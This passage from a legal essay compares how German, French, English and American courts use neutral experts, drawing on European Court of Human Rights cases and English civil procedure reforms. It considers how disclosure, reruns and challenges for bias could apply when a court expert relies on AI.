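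The usual reply is that the court's own expert becomes a kind of secret judge. Judges appoint experts because they don't understand the subject, so they can't easily tell when the expert is wrong. Timmerbeil cites studies, reported in 1986, in which German courts followed the court's expert in 95% of cases. When American courts appointed an expert, juries agreed with that expert in 56 of 58 cases. These figures suggest that a party who wants to correct a mistake should do so before the report reaches the judge, though they don't show that the experts were wrong, since a court should nearly always follow a good one.

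### How German courts use experts

A German judge usually picks from a list of experts and gives priority to people officially designated for the field. If both parties agree on an expert, the judge must appoint that person. The judge then writes the questions and has to show the parties every instruction given to the expert.

Either party can challenge the expert for bias on the same grounds that would apply to a judge, such as friendship with the opponent. The expert normally submits a written report, and the court can call the expert to a hearing to explain it. The judge asks questions first. The lawyers then tend to ask only a few polite ones, because attacking the expert would mean criticising the choice of the judge who is about to decide the case.

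A judge who finds the report unconvincing can appoint another expert. The parties can also hire their own experts, but German courts treat those experts' reports as part of the party's argument, not as evidence. Since the 1990s, however, the Federal Court of Justice has required judges who reject such a report to explain why.

Timmerbeil invents a case to show how this can go wrong. Paul gets headaches and pains after an appendix operation and needs a second operation, which costs $20,000. Most specialists use a method that would lead them to blame the first operation. The judge appoints Emma, a well-known supporter of a rival method that would not. Taking one side in a scientific dispute does not count as bias, so Paul cannot have her removed. She is not obliged to mention the majority's method in her report, and she leaves it out because it might confuse the judge. When Paul's lawyer politely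 asks about it, she says that hers is the modern one. Paul loses the case and has to pay her fees.

Timmerbeil admits this may be an extreme case. But the main remedy he offers Paul is an appeal in which the court hears the facts again, and the 2002 reform had already restricted such appeals.

### A French expertise in order

French procedure relies more on involving the parties while the expert is still working. Under the *contradictoire* principle, a court may base its decision only on what the parties could see and answer. Article 16 of the French code of civil procedure requires judges to enforce this principle and to follow it themselves, even when they raise a point of law that neither party mentioned. Translators call it the "adversarial principle" in English, which is confusing because the principle applies no matter who leads the inquiry.

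Suppose a French court orders a full expert investigation (*expertise*) of the damp cellar. The order names the expert, defines the task and sets a deadline. The expert may answer other questions only if the parties agree in writing, and may never give an opinion on the law. The expert could report that the seal is 2 millimetres thick where the manufacturer recommends 3, but not that the builder broke the contract.

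The expert then calls the parties to a meeting at the house. They can bring their lawyers and technical advisers. The owner might point out where the water first appeared, and the builder might ask for an extra hole near the drain. The parties must hand over the documents the expert needs, such as the delivery notes, and each side must be able to see what the other has supplied. If somebody refuses, the expert can ask the judge to order it.

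After the tests, the expert usually sends the parties preliminary findings and sets a deadline for their written observations. The code does not require preliminary findings, but judges often ask for them. The builder might respond that half the samples came from a patch of wall the owner had later repaired. Under article 276, the expert must consider any observations that arrive on time and explain in the final report what he or she did about them. The report then goes to the judge, who may disagree with it.

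This procedure would have helped Paul. His adviser could have raised the majority's method in response to a draft, and Emma would have had to address it in writing before the judge read her conclusions.

A party whom the expert never invited to the drilling can ask the court to annul the report, but generally has to show that the breach did some harm. In the French administrative courts, which hear claims against public bodies, experts must give the parties at least four days' notice of each step. The highest of these courts, the Conseil d'État, has been less clear about what happens when an expert fails to do so. In 1988 it treated a breach as a reason to set aside a judgment based on the report, but in 1991 it allowed a court to use an irregular report for information, because the party could comment on it afterwards.

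### When commenting at trial is too late

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mantovanelli v. France* (1997) is the leading decision on whether later comments are enough. Jocelyne Mantovanelli, aged 20, went into hospital in Nancy in 1981 with an infected thumb. Over the next year or so, doctors anaesthetised her eleven times with halothane. She died of hepatitis in March 1982. Her parents believed the halothane had killed her and sued the hospital.

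The administrative court appointed a professor to report on the case. He read the medical files and interviewed five hospital staff, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had performed the last operation. Nobody told the parents when the interviews would take place, and they first learned from the finished report which documents he had used. The professor concluded that the doctors had used halothane properly and that Jocelyne had died from a reaction peculiar to her.

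The parents asked for a new report. The French courts agreed that the professor had broken the rules but relied on his findings. The appeal court said the parents had received the report and had raised no valid objection to its contents.

The European Court of Human Rights decided, by five votes to four, that the trial had been unfair. Its decision depended on the particular facts. The professor had to answer the same question as the French court, which was whether the hospital had been negligent. The judges lacked the medical knowledge to check his answer, so his report was likely to dominate their decision. The people he interviewed all worked for the parents' opponent. Involving the parents would have been easy, because the work consisted only of interviews and reading. In these circumstances, the parents could have commented effectively only before the professor submitted his report.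 The European Court did not create a general right to attend an expert's interviews or see every document, and it did not think that breaking the French notice rule was enough by itself to make the trial unfair.

Three of the dissenting judges replied that the parents had had more than three years to comment and could have hired a medical expert. The fourth pointed out that the parents had asked for a new report without giving any scientific reason to doubt the old one. The criticism is fair, but I think the majority had the better argument. An expert hired afterwards could have criticised the professor's reasoning, but could not have asked the anaesthetist the questions the professor forgot to ask.

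The European Court of Human Rights applied the same reasoning to a criminal case in *Cottin v. Belgium* (2005). A doctor examined an assault victim without the accused man present, and he could criticise the report only at the hearing. The appeal court relied on the report and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a fine. According to the Court's summary, a second medical report, on the damages he owed, did have to respect the *contradictoire* principle, so he had more say over that report than over the one used to convict him.

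Decaigny (2014), in *Inquisitorial and Adversarial Expert Examinations in the Case Law*, notes that the report in *Cottin* concerned only how badly the victim was hurt, not whether the accused was guilty, so this protection can apply even when an expert's report doesn't settle the whole case. Decaigny distinguishes three points at which a party can take part: when the court orders the examination, while the expert carries it out, and before the expert finishes the report. Sometimes a party cannot reasonably attend the examination itself, for example a gynaecological one, but that doesn't justify keeping the party from seeing a draft of the report.

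A party who has taken part properly in examining the official expert's evidence may not be entitled to a rival expert as well. In *C.B. v. Austria* (2013), which Decaigny also discusses, the Austrian courts refused to admit a private expert's opinion in a sexual abuse case. The European court found no violation. The private expert had helped the defence comment on the official expert's methods, the official expert had answered those comments in the final report, and the defence had questioned the official expert at length in court.

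### Taking an AI through the same steps

An AI cannot swear an oath or be liable for a careless report, so for now a court would have to appoint a human who relies on one. The choice of system may still matter more than the choice of person, so the court should let the parties object to the system before naming it in the order. The court could also avoid Paul's problem by ordering the expert to have the AI apply every method that a substantial number of specialists accept, and to report where the results differ. An AI could perhaps do this in minutes, while a human expert would need days.

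The parties would also need to be able to challenge the system for bias. *Expert bias due to his professional relationship* summarises *Test-Achats v. Belgium* (2022), in which a consumer association sued an insurer for discriminating by age. The court's expert submitted his report in 2008. The next year, while the case was pending, a university institute that he chaired formed a partnership with the insurer. The Belgian court refused to exclude his report and based its decision largely on it. The European court held that this was unfair. By the same logic, the builder should be able to object if the company behind the court's AI has a large contract with the owner's insurer.

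Decaigny describes another kind of conflict, from *Bönisch v. Austria* (1985). The court's expert was the director of the food institute whose report had led to the prosecution, so he looked more like a witness against the accused than a neutral adviser. The European court held that the defence had not had an equal chance to present its own expert evidence. Similarly, a tax authority might use an AI to pick out suspicious returns. If a taxpayer went to court, the same AI should not advise the judge on whether it had flagged the return correctly.

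Meetings with the parties would have to cover both the physical evidence and the instructions to the AI. The owner and the builder should attend the drilling as before, because an AI can only analyse the samples it gets. They should also see the prompt and the list of documents before the AI starts. For example, the builder will want to remove the word "thin" from a question about how much damp the thin seal caused, because it assumes that the seal was thin.

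An AI could answer hundreds of written observations in an afternoon, but a full answer would not prove that the observations had made any difference, as with the verdicts in Maegherman's experiment. The human expert should therefore have to say whether each serious observation changed the result and, if it did, show the new analysis.

Questioning the AI at the hearing would be of limited use, because its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Lawyers would learn more from testing it on new inputs. The human expert, rather than the AI, should defend the report in court.

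The parties have a much stronger case for a second opinion if the AI's findings change. In *G.B. v. France* (2001), an expert's opinion shifted against a man on trial for rape, and the French court refused to order another report. The European Court of Human Rights found this unfair. A software update could cause a similar shift between an AI's preliminary findings and its final report.

### Must the expert do the investigating?

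All this assumes that a human expert may hand the analysis to an AI. Dutch law requires an appointed expert to investigate in person. In *Judicial experts using AI*, Keijser explains how this rule might apply to AI. Keijser is an IT expert and board secretary of the foundation that runs the Dutch register of court experts. Experts can choose their own methods and tools, but they need the parties' approval before bringing in another expert. An AI could count as either a tool or another expert, which makes these rules hard to apply.

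In Keijser's example of safe use, an expert investigates alone, writes the report, and then asks a language model whether the report's answers follow logically from the findings. This resembles peer review and doesn't break any rule. The expert should remove names from the report before giving it to the model, and should state in the report which model they used and what they asked.

Keijser is unsure whether an expert who asks an AI the court's own question is still investigating in person. Asking an AI differs from consulting a scientific article, because the article's author did not have the case file or propose an answer to this dispute. I would use a stricter test and ask whether the expert could have noticed a wrong answer. An engineer who has an AI calculate water pressure can check the result roughly by hand. But if the engineer asks the AI who is responsible for the damp, and agrees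 because the answer sounds sensible, the engineer has not really investigated anything. The French code also requires experts to carry out their task personally, so the same problem would arise there.

### What the expert should disclose

According to Keijser, an expert who uses AI to investigate should disclose the system, the information given to it, the prompt, the results and the underlying sources. The expert should also check the results against their own knowledge and explain why the results are adequate. Keijser adds that Dutch courts have begun to expect similar openness from parties who use AI.

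This is a good list, but I would add the exact version and settings of the system. Keijser leaves open how an appeal court could verify the work, and providers often update or withdraw their models. In the Mantovanelli case, more than three years passed between the expert's report and the hearing. Many commercial models would no longer be available by then, so the court might need to require the provider to keep a copy running until the last appeal is over.

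The expert should also disclose every run, not just the one in the report. Suppose the expert puts the cellar file through the AI twenty times, and thirteen runs identify the seal as the cause while seven identify the drain. A report that attached only one of the thirteen would be very misleading about the evidence, even if it described that run accurately. Without a complete log, an expert could keep rerunning the AI until the result matched their own view.

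### Can a party rerun the analysis?

The rules described so far let the parties comment on an expert's work, but none clearly lets a party repeat it with different inputs. That right would probably be the most valuable one if the expert were an AI.

Suppose the AI estimates that 70% of the water came through the seal, assuming from a single measurement that the drain had a slope of 1%. The builder reruns the analysis with a slope of 0.5%, and the share drops to 30%. The court can then see that the case may depend on one measurement, which somebody should take again, although the result doesn't prove that the builder is right. The builder could also rerun the analysis without the owner's moisture readings, or swap the parties' names to check whether the AI favors one of them.

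In France, a party might already be able to get a rerun by requesting one in its written observations, because the expert would have to report what came of it. Decaigny lists what matters when an accused person asks for an alternative examination, including how crucial the evidence is, whether there are serious doubts about it and whether a new examination is feasible. A rerun usually costs very little, so a court would find it harder to justify the kind of refusal the defence repeatedly met at Outreau.

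Reruns would also make late comments more useful than they were for the Mantovanellis, who could not repeat the professor's interviews. But the parties would still need to take part early. If the expert drilled in the wrong places, a rerun cannot supply the missing samples, and a judge who has already read that the seal is to blame may find it hard to set that conclusion aside.

A party with a capable AI advocate could abuse the right by trying a thousand variations and showing the judge only the one that helps. The court could prevent this by running the system itself and keeping a log that both sides can read. A party without technical help might not know what to vary, so the court's expert should try the obvious alternatives without being asked. If the parties have serious grounds to suspect an error built into the system, they need a different AI or a human expert rather than a rerun.

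### The Bulgarian insurance case

A case now before the EU's Court of Justice raises several of these issues. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers before the Sofia District Court. That court would base its decision on an expert's report, written with help from software that generates results automatically or uses elements of AI. The software was not intended for the European market, but the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The Sofia court asked the Court of Justice ten questions, mostly about the EU's AI Act.

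| Questions | What the Sofia court wants to know |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Does the AI Act treat software that helps an expert as high-risk, and may a court rely on a report made with software not intended for the EU market? |
| 3 to 8 | How far must the expert check, adapt and explain what the software produced? |
| 9 and 10 | Can a court ask about rules that do not apply yet, and do they cover legal relationships that began earlier? |

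The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet. EU Law Radar listed the case as pending in August 2026.

If the answer to question 1 is no, most of questions 3 to 8 may become irrelevant, because they rely on article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation only for decisions based on high-risk systems. The high-risk category includes AI used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar thinks that a literal reading excludes the expert's software, because an expert is not a judicial authority. I am less sure, since a court-appointed expert arguably does work on the court's behalf.

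EU Law Radar suggests that the Court of Justice could borrow from its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. In that case, a credit agency calculated a score and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that the score counted as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. If German judges really follow their experts in 95% of cases, they must draw strongly on the experts' reports. On this approach, the expert's signature would not settle whether a human had made the decision.

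Question 7 is whether the expert must explain the algorithm in full, including elementary calculations. EU Law Radar sees a problem with either answer. If the expert must, courts could hardly use commercial software, because no vendor will reveal how it works. If not, the parties will learn only as much as the software licence allows. Rerunning the software could solve part of this problem, since an insurer could change the inputs and see how the result changes without reading the code. That wouldn't explain every calculation, but it would let the insurer find out which ones matter.

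The right to a fair trial will still apply, whatever the court says about the AI Act. An insurer that first learned about the software from the finished report could make much the same complaint as the Mantovanellis, at least if the judge couldn't check the calculations and refused to order a new report.

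## What happened when England made opposing parties share an expert?

In Germany and France, the judge chooses the expert. England adopted a milder approach in 1999, when new rules allowed courts to require opposing parties to instruct a single expert jointly. The parties normally choose the expert themselves, which suits lawyers who are used to running their own cases. A common-law court that wanted an AI expert would probably start with a similar arrangement.

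### The complaint about hired experts

Lord Woolf, a senior judge, reviewed English civil justice in the mid-1990s and published an interim report in June 1995 and a final one in July 1996. He thought uncontrolled adversarial procedure was the main cause of cost and delay. According to The Lawyer's *Streamlining the system*, experts caused more concern than anything except discovery. In one case with ten parties, the court allowed each party to call ten experts.

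*Expert Evidence* (Woolf, 1996), a consultation paper issued between the two reports, set out the criticisms. Experts sometimes behaved like advocates, and lawyers pressed them to "improve" their reports. When a court ordered the two sides' experts to meet and narrow their differences, some solicitors told their expert not to agree to anything. Solicitors also competed for the same few senior specialists, so reports took a long time.

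The interim report proposed that courts appoint more experts of their own, and lawyers strongly resisted. They argued that a court's expert might take over the judge's job and hide real disagreement within a field. They also predicted that the parties would hire their own experts anyway, so a case would have three experts instead of two. Woolf accepted that this could happen, but thought the neutral expert would usually justify the fee by helping the parties settle or the judge decide.

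It is unclear how common the abuses were. In a doctoral thesis, Deller (2024) found no reliable data showing that problems with party experts were acute around 2000. The Nuffield Foundation's *Improving civil justice reform* (2026) likewise concludes that the major reviews of English civil justice, including Woolf's, started from anecdotal evidence.

### One expert with two sets of instructions

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules put most of Woolf's ideas about experts into law in April 1999. Under rule 35.3, as summarised in the Open University's *The Civil Procedure Rules*, experts must help the court, and this duty overrides any obligation to whoever pays them. Experts must confirm in their reports that they understand this duty.

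Rule 35.7 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) allows the court to direct that only one expert gives evidence on an issue, even if both parties want their own. The Ministry of Justice's accompanying practice direction says that one expert should deal with a matter "where possible". If the parties cannot agree on an expert, the court can choose one from a list they supply or decide on another way of choosing.

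Under rule 35.8, each party may instruct this single joint expert but must send the other side a copy of the instructions at the same time. If the damp cellar were in England, the owner might ask the expert to measure the seal, the builder might ask for the slope of the drain, and each would see what the other had asked.

After the report arrives, each party may send the expert written questions under rule 35.6. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* limits each party to one set of proportionate questions, sent within 28 days. Normally the parties may only ask the expert to clarify the report, not to defend it. A party who thinks the expert is wrong therefore needs another remedy, and the courts soon had to decide what that should be.

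### How party control came back

*Daniels v Walker* reached the Court of Appeal in May 2000, about a year after the rules took effect, with Woolf presiding. The Law Gazette reported that a man severely injured in a road accident was claiming damages, and the parties disagreed about whether he needed full-time or part-time care. They jointly instructed an occupational therapist. The defendant disliked her recommendations and asked to use another expert, but the judge refused.

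The Court of Appeal allowed the defendant's appeal. Woolf treated a joint report as the first step and said a dissatisfied party should begin by putting questions to the joint expert. If the answers don't settle the matter, and the party's reasons for wanting another opinion are not fanciful, the court should normally let the party obtain one, unless the claim is too small to justify the expense. The two experts should then discuss their differences. The judge should wait until they have done so before deciding whether the party may rely on the new expert at trial, and hearing both experts in person should be a last resort.

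In the cellar case, if the joint expert blamed the builder, the builder would first ask how the expert had measured the drain. If the answer was poor, a second report costing £3,000 would be reasonable in a dispute over £40,000, but not in one over £2,000.

Some barristers saw this as a retreat. Gatehouse Chambers wrote that lawyers had expected the new rules to end "trial by experts", and that the decision seemed to significantly weaken the courts' resistance to separate experts. In later cases, parties could still seek permission to use their own experts. In *Edwards v Bruce & Hyslop (Brucast) Ltd* (2009), Mr Justice Coulson dealt with a dispute in which a specialist judge had ordered a single joint expert and later let one party rely on its own expert's report. *The Single Joint Expert and Lord Woolf's staggered approach* (Mosby, 2024) describes an appeal against a judge who had refused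 such permission. The appeal judge held that the refusal was premature because the first judge did not yet have the evidence to make a reliable decision.

The courts were much stricter about private contact. In *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001), a clinical negligence case, the claimant's side wanted to meet one of the joint experts without the defendant's lawyers. The Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* reports that the Court of Appeal unanimously refused. Lord Justice Simon Brown said one party should "never" have sole access to a joint expert without the other's consent. Woolf added that the joint report should normally be the evidence, with as little cross-examination as possible.

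Barring private meetings with a shared expert protects the other party from arguments it cannot hear or answer, which was the unfairness that troubled the European court in the Mantovanelli case. But English lawyers had relied on private conferences to understand technical evidence and find its weak points. After *Peet*, they could no longer hold these conferences with the shared expert, who knew most about the case.

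### The advisers behind the joint expert

A party can still pay a second specialist to read the joint report in private and draft the questions. Lawyers sometimes call this person a shadow expert. Shadow experts give no evidence, so the court may never learn that they exist.

These advisers can use up the savings. Suppose an expert on damp charges £3,000. Sharing one expert instead of hiring two saves £3,000, but if the owner and the builder each pay an adviser £1,500 to check the joint report, that saving is gone. A joint expert saves fees only if each adviser costs less than half as much as an expert. The trial itself may still cost less, because the judge has one report to read and fewer witnesses to hear.

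The burden of checking a joint report is also uneven. An insurer with engineers on its staff can do it at almost no extra cost, but a homeowner has to hire somebody or trust the report. Woolf's paper had described a similar imbalance before the reforms, since hospitals and chemical companies could ask their own specialists whether a claim was any good.

An AI adviser that costs a few pounds could explain the joint report and suggest questions for the expert. This would restore most of the saving and help the homeowner most. The parties would then use AI advocates to check a neutral expert, so the two approaches may work better together than as alternatives.

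### Did sharing an expert save money?

In the government's first evaluation, *Emerging Findings* (2001), the Lord Chancellor's Department thought that single joint experts had worked well, that they had probably contributed to a less adversarial culture and earlier settlements, and that they might have reduced costs. In its 2002 follow-up, the department still thought it was too early for a firm view on the cost of litigation as a whole.

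This evidence is fairly weak because England introduced joint experts at the same time as active case management by judges, new rules on settlement offers and new steps before a claim could begin. Nobody randomly assigned similar cases to one expert or two, so any of these changes could explain any increase in early settlements.

Woolf later conceded, the Law Gazette reported, that costs were not under as much control as he would like. He praised joint statements, in which the experts for both sides work together on a single document, for saving time and money, but he did not think they suited every case. The Nuffield Foundation notes that the government adopted nearly all of Woolf's recommendations, yet finds that the major reviews produced no enduring improvement in access to justice. That finding covers the whole programme, and joint experts may have done better than the rest of it.

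Joint experts seem to have lasted where the parties mainly disagree about money. In *All for One or One for All* (2002), a note on *Peet*, the law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain read the decision as making a joint expert the norm on the amount of damages, with separate experts only in special circumstances. The respondents to Woolf's consultation had similarly thought that the parties to a medical negligence case might share an expert on the amount of damages, but probably not on whether the doctor was at fault.

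### Why American judges rarely appoint experts

American federal judges have had a stronger power for decades. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may appoint an expert without a request from either party, and may choose someone neither party suggested. The parties can question the expert under oath before trial, cross-examine the expert at trial and still call their own experts. In most civil cases they also pay the expert's fee, in shares the judge sets.

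Few judges use the power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges and published the results in 1993. Of the 431 who responded, only 86 (20%) had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and about half of those had done it just once. Most of the judges thought such an expert could be helpful in some cases, but they regarded an appointment as an extraordinary step, suitable only when the parties' own evidence had failed to inform the court.

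Parties also rarely suggested an appointment, and judges often realised they needed help only shortly before trial, when it was too late to find somebody. Paying the expert was awkward, especially if one party was poor. The survey is old, but the role remains specialised. *The Neutral Voice* (Bolmer, 2026) still presents it as a tool for complex litigation in which a jury would struggle with conflicting methods.

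The English rules spare judges the problem of finding an expert by leaving the search to the parties, and they make judges consider a joint expert early. An AI system that a court kept ready would remove most of the remaining practical obstacles, because it would be available the same day and cost little. It would not remove the judges' main reason for hesitating, which was respect for the parties' right to present their own case. English judges also respected that right in *Daniels*, even though the rules favoured a single expert.

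### Which disputes suit a joint AI expert?

The English practice direction lists factors for judges to consider before ordering a joint expert. Two that also apply to AI are whether separate experts would be proportionate to the amount at stake, and whether the subject is an established area of knowledge or one on which experts are likely to differ.

| | Settled science | Disputed science |
|---|---|---|
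| Small claim | A joint AI expert, with written questions and usually no second report | A joint AI expert that reports the result under each accepted view |
| Large claim | A joint AI expert first, then a second expert if a party has good reasons | Separate human experts, with AI helping to list where they differ |

The cost of resealing the cellar belongs in the first column, because builders' prices are easy to check. The source of the water might belong there too, if everyone accepts the same way of tracing it. A claim that the damp had caused the owner's chronic fatigue would belong in the second, because a single expert, human or AI, could make an unresolved medical controversy look settled.

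With AI experts, the amount at stake should matter less in deciding whether to allow a second report. English courts deny second reports in small cases because human experts are expensive, but a second AI report might cost very little. The judge's time in deciding between the two reports would still be expensive. The state of the science would therefore become a more important test than the amount at stake, although a second report from a closely related system would be a poor check on the first.

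*Peet* would be hard to apply to an AI expert. A court can forbid the owner to meet the joint expert alone, but if that expert relies on a commercial model, the owner can subscribe to the same model and practise on it. After a few hundred attempts, the owner may know which wording of the instructions produces a report that blames the seal. Rule 35.8 requires the owner to copy those instructions to the builder, but the copy would not reveal the earlier attempts. The safest answer is probably to have the parties agree on neutral wording, or to run the analysis on each side's wording and show the judge both results. If the two results differ much, the system is too sensitive to wording to serve as a joint expert on that question.

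### What English experts may have to declare about AI

Some experts started using AI before there were rules for it. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on English civil procedure, cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. It also cites an American case, *Kohls v Ellison*, in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information. In February 2026, the Council proposed that experts should explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and name the tools they used.

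The final report, published at the end of October, kept the declaration but narrowed it. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026) explains that experts would make the declaration if AI had generated or influenced the substance of their reports. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), it should give enough detail for the court and the opposing parties to test the evidence. The rule for ordinary witnesses would be stricter. They would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because their evidence should be in their own words.

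*Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes the Council's two main reasons for treating experts this way as transparency and a level playing field. The Council rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare their use of AI, and it did not want parties to need permission to use it. The committee that writes the rules still has to act on these recommendations.

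Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a member of the working group, urged experts to start disclosing their AI use immediately. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports her warning that experts might outsource their opinions to an AI agent and lose their independent judgment. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a social worker instructed as an expert had used Microsoft Copilot in a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later report. The judge, who found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work, could not give the evidence much weight.

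Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F [2026] EWFC 187 (B)* describes a case that another family judge decided the same year. A father had objected to a welfare officer's use of an undisclosed assessment tool. He lost the case, but the judge questioned whether it was fair to rely on unpublished tools that neither the parties nor the court could examine.

The Council's final position is weakest on naming the AI tool. Smith expects declarations to cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate, but to identify the tool only in exceptional cases. The interim report raised a reasonable concern, when discussing lawyers, that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. But an opponent who does not know which system the expert used cannot rerun the analysis. Parties who share an expert could avoid this problem by naming the system and its version in their instructions.

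## Where do common-law countries already use neutral inquiry?

A joint expert adds some neutral inquiry to a case that the parties otherwise run, but some common-law proceedings are meant to be neutral inquiries throughout. Judges in American disability hearings and British benefits tribunals, and coroners at English inquests, are meant to find out what happened instead of choosing between two accounts. They may look beyond the facts the parties put forward, which a German civil judge generally may not do. People still want representatives in these proceedings, and often seem to do better with one, even though a neutral inquiry should leave a representative little to do.

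### American disability hearings

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose health prevents them from working. If the agency turns down a claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides independently. Nobody argues against the claim on the agency's behalf. The judge reviews the medical records, questions the claimant, hears experts if necessary, and decides.

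The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales, a truck driver, said he had injured his back at work, and his own doctor testified for him. The hearing examiner, as these judges were then called, gave more weight to written reports from doctors who did not testify. Perales objected that the examiner was acting as both lawyer and judge. The Court replied that an examiner develops the facts and does not act as counsel. It also inferred that the system was fair because claimants won about 44% of these hearings. That argument is weak, because a win rate cannot show whether the right people won.

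In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Social Security claimants could raise points in court that they had not raised in the agency's own appeal process. Four of the justices in the majority wrote that the judge in a Social Security hearing must investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against benefits. If the agency is responsible for investigating, it makes less sense to punish a claimant for failing to spot an issue.

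The judges' decisions vary widely. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers about 3.3 million decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. It estimates that a typical claim had a 42% chance of success before a judge near the strict end and an 88% chance before one near the generous end. Even within the middle half of judges, the gap was 20 percentage points.

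These estimates account for the claimant's age, type of impairment and many other factors. GAO had no measure of how severe each impairment was, but the agency generally assigns cases to judges at random, so strict judges should not have received weaker claims. The agency's officials were not surprised by the variation, because many appeals are close calls.

Approval rates still vary widely between judges. Individual judges approved between 8.6% and 98.2% of claims in the year to July 2026, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, which republishes the agency's data. Those are raw figures for the most extreme judges, so they are not comparable with GAO's estimates, but neutral judges can clearly still disagree about who deserves to win.

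### What a representative adds

About 89% of the claimants in GAO's data had a representative, usually an attorney. GAO found that their odds of winning were 2.9 times those of similar claimants without one. Because this figure compares odds rather than chances, if a claimant without a representative had a 40% chance of winning, a similar claimant with one would have a chance of about 66%.

Part of this gap probably comes from selection. Representatives are paid only if the claimant wins, so they have a reason to turn away weak cases. Selection can also make GAO's figures for vocational experts, who testify about the jobs a claimant could do, misleading. Claimants were less likely to win if one of these experts testified. But judges usually call the experts only after a claimant has failed to qualify on medical grounds alone, so the testimony may not have lowered anyone's chances.

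The agency's officials also thought representatives helped by completing the medical records and presenting the case well. GAO could not tell how much of the gap was due to this help and how much to selection.

A better test is to offer representation at random. *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012), by James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak, did this with Harvard law students' offers to represent people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer had no statistically significant effect on who won, and it delayed the decisions. However, many people who received no offer found a representative elsewhere, which would hide some of the benefit of representation. Unemployment appeals also tend to depend on why somebody lost a job, whereas a disability claim may depend on years of medical records.

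Representation in disability hearings therefore probably has a smaller effect than GAO's comparison suggests, but it would be surprising if the effect were zero. In fiscal year 2015, judges each disposed of an average of 44 cases a month, or about two per working day. Even with staff to help, a judge working at that speed cannot spend long looking for a missing hospital scan.

### When nobody objects

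A hearing without an opponent is also easier to corrupt. In 2017 a retired disability judge was sentenced to four years in prison for scheming with an attorney to fraudulently obtain benefits for thousands of claimants. The US Department of Justice called it a $550 million fraud. A lawyer for the agency at the hearings would have had a reason to ask why this attorney's clients kept winning.

A claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, and the agency did not review a random sample of approvals until 2011. Its main internal measure of a judge's quality still relied on cases that claimants had appealed, which were less than a quarter of the total. An agency that used a neutral AI fact-finder would have the same problem, so it should regularly check some decisions that nobody has complained about.

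### Tribunals that help the claimant

In Britain, people who are refused a benefit can appeal to an independent tribunal. Sir Andrew Leggatt's 2001 review of tribunals recommended what he called an enabling approach, in which the tribunal helps people take part and, as far as possible, makes up for their lack of skill or legal knowledge. For example, if a man appealing over a disability benefit says he can walk to the shop, an enabling judge would ask how long it takes him, whether he has to stop, and how he feels the next day.

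The inquiry begins before the appeal, when the department that pays the benefit considers the claim. The leading account of how it should work is *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a Northern Irish case decided by the House of Lords, then the highest British court. Thomas Kerr, who lived on benefits, took responsibility for his brother's funeral after the police traced Kerr. He claimed a payment towards the cost, but the rules excluded him if an equally close relative was not on benefits. He had another brother and a sister, but the family had been out of touch for more than 20 years and he did not know whether either was on benefits.

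The department could have found out the circumstances of Kerr's siblings from its own records if it had their names and dates of birth. It never asked Kerr for the dates, either directly or on its claim form. A tribunal nevertheless rejected his claim because he had not proved those circumstances, and a social security commissioner agreed.

The House of Lords decided in Kerr's favour. Baroness Hale described the handling of a claim as "a co-operative process of investigation". The department knows what information it needs, so it must ask the right questions. The claimant must answer them as well as possible, and the department must look up what only it can find. If a fact is still missing, its absence normally counts against whichever side failed to do its part. If both did everything they reasonably could, the claimant loses when the missing fact is a basic condition of the benefit, and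 the department loses when it is an exception.

This would be a good rule for AI. An AI with access to the department's records could have checked on Kerr's brother and sister in seconds, but only if it had asked for their dates of birth. The rule in *Kerr* makes the department bear the loss when its system fails to ask a necessary question, so the department cannot save money by using a system that asks too few.

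The case also shows the risk of relying on neutral procedure alone. The tribunal and the commissioner were both supposed to be inquisitorial, yet both put the burden on the wrong person. Kerr won almost five years after the funeral, at a hearing where each side had a senior barrister.

*The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn, 1989) estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%. The estimate allowed for some differences between the cases, though part of the gap could still reflect which people had representatives. The hearings were informal, but the law was complicated, and people without a representative often did not know what they had to prove.

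Tribunals later became more active, and research by Michael Adler in the 2000s found a much smaller gap. Genn and two colleagues watched hearings for *Tribunals for Diverse Users* (2006) and concluded that an enabling judge could make up for some, but not all, of a person's difficulties in presenting a case. This suggests that better questioning can replace part of a representative's work, and an AI could probably help with the questioning.

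### Inquests and the families' lawyers

A coroner investigates deaths in custody and deaths that seem violent or unnatural or have no known cause. The investigation may include a public hearing, called an inquest. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) list the four questions it must answer: who died, and when, where and how. The coroner is not allowed to decide that a named person is liable in civil or criminal law. In theory, therefore, nobody has a case to prove, and everyone taking part helps the coroner find the right questions.

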